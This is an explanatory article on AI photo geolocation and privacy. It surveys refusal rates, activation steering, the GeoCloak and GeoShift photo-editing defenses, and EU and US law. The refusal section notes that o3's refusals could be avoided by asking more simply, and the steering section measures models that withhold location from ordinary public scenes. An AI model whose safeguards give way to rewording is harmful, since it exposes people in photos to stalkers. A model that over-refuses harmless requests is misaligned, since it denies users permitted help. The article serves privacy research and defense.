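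Releasing PIGEON's weights now would add little to what a stalker can already do. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on photos from IM2GPS3k, leaving out those dominated by a famous landmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a chat model that takes no technical skill to use, named the right city for 30.9% of them, compared with 12.1% for GeoCLIP.

Withholding a system makes more sense when it is clearly better than anything the public can use. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also record searches, block accounts and change the model's behaviour later, which it can't do once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Graylark used this kind of control when it closed GeoSpy to the public.

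### Do chat models refuse?

A developer can train a chat model to decline location questions or to name only a country. But the model usually can't tell from a picture and a question whether the person asking took the photo or is looking for someone in it.

Wu and colleagues measured how often five commercial models (two versions of Gemini, GPT-5.4, o3 and Qwen3.5-Plus) refused to locate photos. When the models were simply asked where a photo was taken, the refusal rate was 0.0% for all five. When they were asked to list the clues in the photo first and then reason from the list, o3 refused 28.1% of the time and the others at most 0.2%. The photos were the same, so o3 was reacting to the wording of the request, and someone who met a refusal could get an answer by asking more simply.

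Newer models sometimes give no location. In a small test in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 placed 70% of the unaltered photos within 200 km of their true location, and the same share within 2,500 km. Its average error was only 17 km, so it probably gave no usable location for the other 30%. GPT-5 probably gave none for 13%. These figures don't show whether the models refused, perhaps for privacy reasons, or could not tell where the photos were taken.

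Refusing every request would also be a poor solution, because a tourist who asks about a castle should get an answer. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their answers to the scene. People sorted the test photos into three levels by how much a model should reveal: nothing as specific as a country, a country or city, or the exact place.

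Four small open models chose the right level for 28% to 47% of the photos, where random guessing would get 33%. Qwen3.5-4B revealed too much for 43.6% of the photos and too little for 9.1%, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B revealed too much for 23.0% and too little for 37.0%.

Adding a privacy policy to the model's instructions hardly helped. With Llama 3.2, the share of answers that revealed too much fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but the share that revealed too little rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. The policy made the model more cautious but no better at telling private scenes from public ones.

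The models did contain some of the information they needed. A linear probe on their activations just before they began to answer picked the right level 54% to 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues used this to correct the answers. They took the model's activations h, subtracted the average h̄, and measured how far the result pointed along a direction a that runs from "exact place" to "reveal almost nothing":

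u = (h − h̄) · a

The method shifted the model's activations towards vaguer answers when u was high and towards more detailed ones when u was low, and left them unchanged in between. With this change, Qwen3.5-4B gave the right level of detail for 58.5% of the photos, up from 47.3%, but still revealed too much for 30.7%. Training the model on examples worked better, with 64.2% of answers at the right level and 13.2% too revealing.

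These results are for models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the large commercial ones. They do suggest that developers can train models to give suitably vague answers and measure how well they do it. This training protects people only from users of models that have had it, and anyone running an open model can leave the safeguard out.

### Small pixel changes that mislead an encoder

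People can also alter a photo before posting it. Many of the earlier methods make small changes to pixels all over the image, chosen to mislead a CLIP encoder. In the simplest version, the program looks for a change δ to the image I that makes the similarity

cos( φ(I + δ), φ(I) )

as low as possible, where φ is the image encoder. It keeps each change small, for example at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. GeoShield follows this general approach and concentrates on regions that reveal the location. M-Attack instead moves the embedding towards that of a photo from somewhere else.

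Both methods compute their changes on several CLIP models and rely on those changes misleading other encoders in a similar way. In Wu and colleagues' test, GeoShield reduced Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy at naming the city from 31.1% to 11.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 51.3% to 33.2%. So the protection carries over to models with unknown encoders, but it was much weaker against the strongest model.

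*Hiding in Plain Sight* uses GeoCLIP to choose the changes and an image generator to make them, aiming to make each photo look as if it was taken in a chosen false location. The researchers tested GPT-5 on photos from DoxBench, which were taken in California. The share of photos that GPT-5 placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 20% to between 0% and 3%, depending on the false location. However, when the false location was in Australia, GPT-5's median error was only 79 km and 96% of its guesses were within 750 km of the true location, so the changes made its guesses less precise but rarely moved them to another continent.

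### How GeoCloak edits a photo

GeoCloak changes what the picture shows. Wu and colleagues observe that the most revealing clue is often a small detail the person posting the photo never noticed. In one of their examples, a floor sign in Khmer script places the scene in Cambodia.

The user supplies the photo and its true location. GeoCloak then repeats these steps up to 20 times:

1. A chat model lists the clues in the photo, marks where each one is, scores it from 0 to 1 for how precisely it reveals the location, and guesses the place.
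2. A second model picks a clue to change, preferring a high score s and a small area r, so that s/r is as large as possible.
3. An image editor replaces text or an object, erases something, adds a misleading object, or changes the style of a background detail.
4. The system undoes the edit if the main objects have changed or if the CLIP similarity between the new and original images is below 0.85.
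5. The first model guesses again. The process stops when it no longer names the right country.

The ratio in the second step keeps the edits small. Suppose a street sign scores 0.9 and covers 1% of the picture, while a façade scores 0.95 and covers 40%. The ratios are 90 and about 2.4, so GeoCloak edits the sign first. When a clue is too large to edit, GeoCloak can also add pixel changes like those described above.

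One photo in the study came from Rabat, Morocco. GeoCloak gave a car a French licence plate, which moved the location guess to Casablanca. Two attempts to change a shop sign altered the picture too much, so the system undid them. It then replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, and the guess moved to Oran, Algeria.

Wu and colleagues tested the edited photos on five chat models, prompting each in two ways, and on GeoVista, a model trained for geolocation that can search the web. They also had two people rate the quality of 100 photos altered by each method, without knowing which method had produced them.

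| Protection | Right city, average of all 11 tests | Right city, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Quality rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.3% | – |
| M-Attack | 24.5% | 37.3% | 2.63 |
| GeoShield | 19.7% | 33.2% | 2.53 |
| GeoCloak | 9.9% | 13.8% | 4.43 |

GeoCloak protects better than the pixel methods and leaves a more natural picture. The gap in quality may be somewhat exaggerated, because the published code for the other two methods crops photos that are not square. Wu and colleagues also report that GeoShield's images have a CLIP similarity of only 0.42 to the originals, and conclude that GeoShield changes the meaning of the picture. That figure is weak evidence because GeoShield is designed to mislead CLIP, so the human ratings are a better guide.

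Most of the protection comes from the edits. On IM2GPS3k, average accuracy was 24.1% without protection, 15.4% with pixel changes alone, 5.1% with edits alone, and 4.0% with both.

The edits also protected photos from systems that are not chat models. City accuracy fell from 12.1% to 5.0% for GeoCLIP and from 30.7% to 5.7% for GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool. When the researchers told the chat models that a photo might contain false clues, the models named the right city for 15.9% of the edited photos, up from 11.1%. In a separate test, training GeoCLIP on edited photos raised its accuracy on them from 7.4% to 9.6%, still well below its 17.0% on the originals.

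The photos that are easiest to locate are also the hardest to protect by editing. When at least 8 of the 11 tests had located a photo correctly, an average of 2.75 still did so after editing. A persistent searcher could try several models, but their answers would conflict and the searcher would not know which to believe.

GeoCloak typically takes 8.3 minutes and costs 32 cents per photo. The user also has to give the photo and its true location to the companies whose models do the editing. Running open models on the user's own computer avoids this but protects less well, and 7.4% of the IM2GPS3k photos were still traced to the right city.

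### Building a consistent false location

*Not Where You Think* presents GeoShift, a system that also edits small clues but first chooses one false location for the whole photo. GeoShift is designed to mislead models that combine many clues. Such a model may still recover the real location after someone erases a sign, so GeoShift gives it clues that all point to the false one.

GeoShift first identifies features it can't easily change, such as the climate, terrain and density of buildings, and looks for a distant place that matches them. It then lists the clues that can be edited, plans changes that all point to the false place, and has an image editor make them. It can also add a faint watermark with the false place name. In one example, GeoShift made a photo of ships in San Diego look as if it was taken in Sydney by changing the name on one ship from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replacing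 the word "Berkeley" with "Sydney", and swapping the American flag for an Australian one.

The researchers compared GeoShift with simpler edits, using GPT-5-mini with web search to locate the photos:

| Change to the photo | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| False watermark only | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Revealing clues removed | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Image editor told only to imitate the false place | 9.5% | 33.9% |
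| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing clues hardly reduced the share of photos placed in the right area, which supports the case for adding false clues that agree with each other. GeoCloak often succeeded by erasing clues, but it checked the result after every edit and continued until its own model predicted the wrong location.

The edits that Gemini 3 Flash planned worked against both GPT-5-mini and Gemini itself. They cut the share of photos Gemini placed within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8% and raised its median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. When the smaller open model Qwen3-VL-30B planned the edits, Gemini still placed 9.3% within 1 km.

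Gemini's edits took about 36 seconds and cost 6 cents per photo, roughly a third of the cost of locating one. The edited photos had an average CLIP similarity of 0.979 to the originals, but the researchers report no ratings by people. With Qwen as planner, the similarity was 0.885 and the photos had more visible distortion.

GeoShift is weaker against someone who asks a model for several possible locations. When GPT-5-mini could make three guesses, at least one was within 25 km of the true location for 27.1% of the protected photos. In 65% of the failures examined, the model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the edits. In the rest, a distinctive building or view revealed the location.

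Several photos from one person are harder to protect than a single photo. If a searcher has a 3.8% chance of placing each protected photo within 1 km, and the photos are again treated as independent, the searcher would place at least one of ten that closely about 32% of the time, compared with 95% for unprotected photos. If every photo pointed to a different false city, the searcher could notice the inconsistency. The researchers suggest giving all photos from one place the same false location, but have not tested this.

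Both systems make a photo inaccurate. That may not matter in a holiday picture with a different street sign in the background, but people who post photos as evidence, for example of storm damage, can't use either system. Editing also can't protect pictures that are already online or that friends post unedited. All the photos in the GeoShift study were outdoor scenes, and neither team tested a tool like Raven, which matches rooms with property listings. Changing a sign or a plate would probably do little against that kind of search, because the room's shape and fittings stay the same.

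### What the law covers

*Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) is a report by the campaign group Privacy International and researchers from three universities, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. It finds that widely available models locate photos quickly and accurately and that most people don't know this. The dangers it lists include stalking and other threats to women, the publication of people's addresses, discriminatory policing, and surveillance by authoritarian states. It also warns that people may become afraid to speak or protest, and that social media companies could make money from locations their users never chose to share.

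The report finds gaps in accountability for these models and calls for harmonised rules on assessing and reducing the risks. Such rules could, for instance, require developers to test how much their models reveal about private scenes, much as Chen and colleagues did. The rules would have less effect on models people have already downloaded.

EU data-protection law covers inferred locations more clearly than US state law does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for inferred information. If a company estimates where a named person took a photo, the estimate is personal data, just as a GPS reading would be. Even a wrong estimate probably counts, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. The company needs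 a legal basis for processing the estimate, and the person can ask to see it and, in many cases, have it deleted.

The source of the location matters more under the EU's older ePrivacy rules. They define location data as data from a communications network or service that shows where a user's device is. A location guessed from a picture does not fit that definition.

The GDPR also does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover the most dangerous searches, such as when a person privately uses a chatbot to find an ex-partner. It would normally apply if that person published the address. Even against a company, people can exercise their rights only if they know that it has searched for them.

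Several US states give extra protection to "precise geolocation", but they wrote their definitions with devices in mind. California's privacy act covers data "derived from a device" that is used to locate a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). A lawyer could argue that a location inferred from a photo qualifies because the phone that took it is a device, but the wording fits a GPS signal better. Virginia's act covers a broader category, information "derived from technology", but the information must directly identify a person's specific location to within 1,750 feet (533 metres). A model's guess may be too uncertain to meet that test.

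These limits are smaller than the smallest standard radius in geolocation research. A guess 900 metres off counts as a "street" level success in a benchmark but would not be precise under either act. It could still be ordinary personal information, since California's definition includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone. But both acts exclude much of the information that people make public themselves, which weakens their protection for photos on an open social media account.

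Both acts regulate businesses above a certain size, not police departments or private individuals. Stalking and harassment laws are more useful against a stalker. They apply to what the person does with a location, however they found it.
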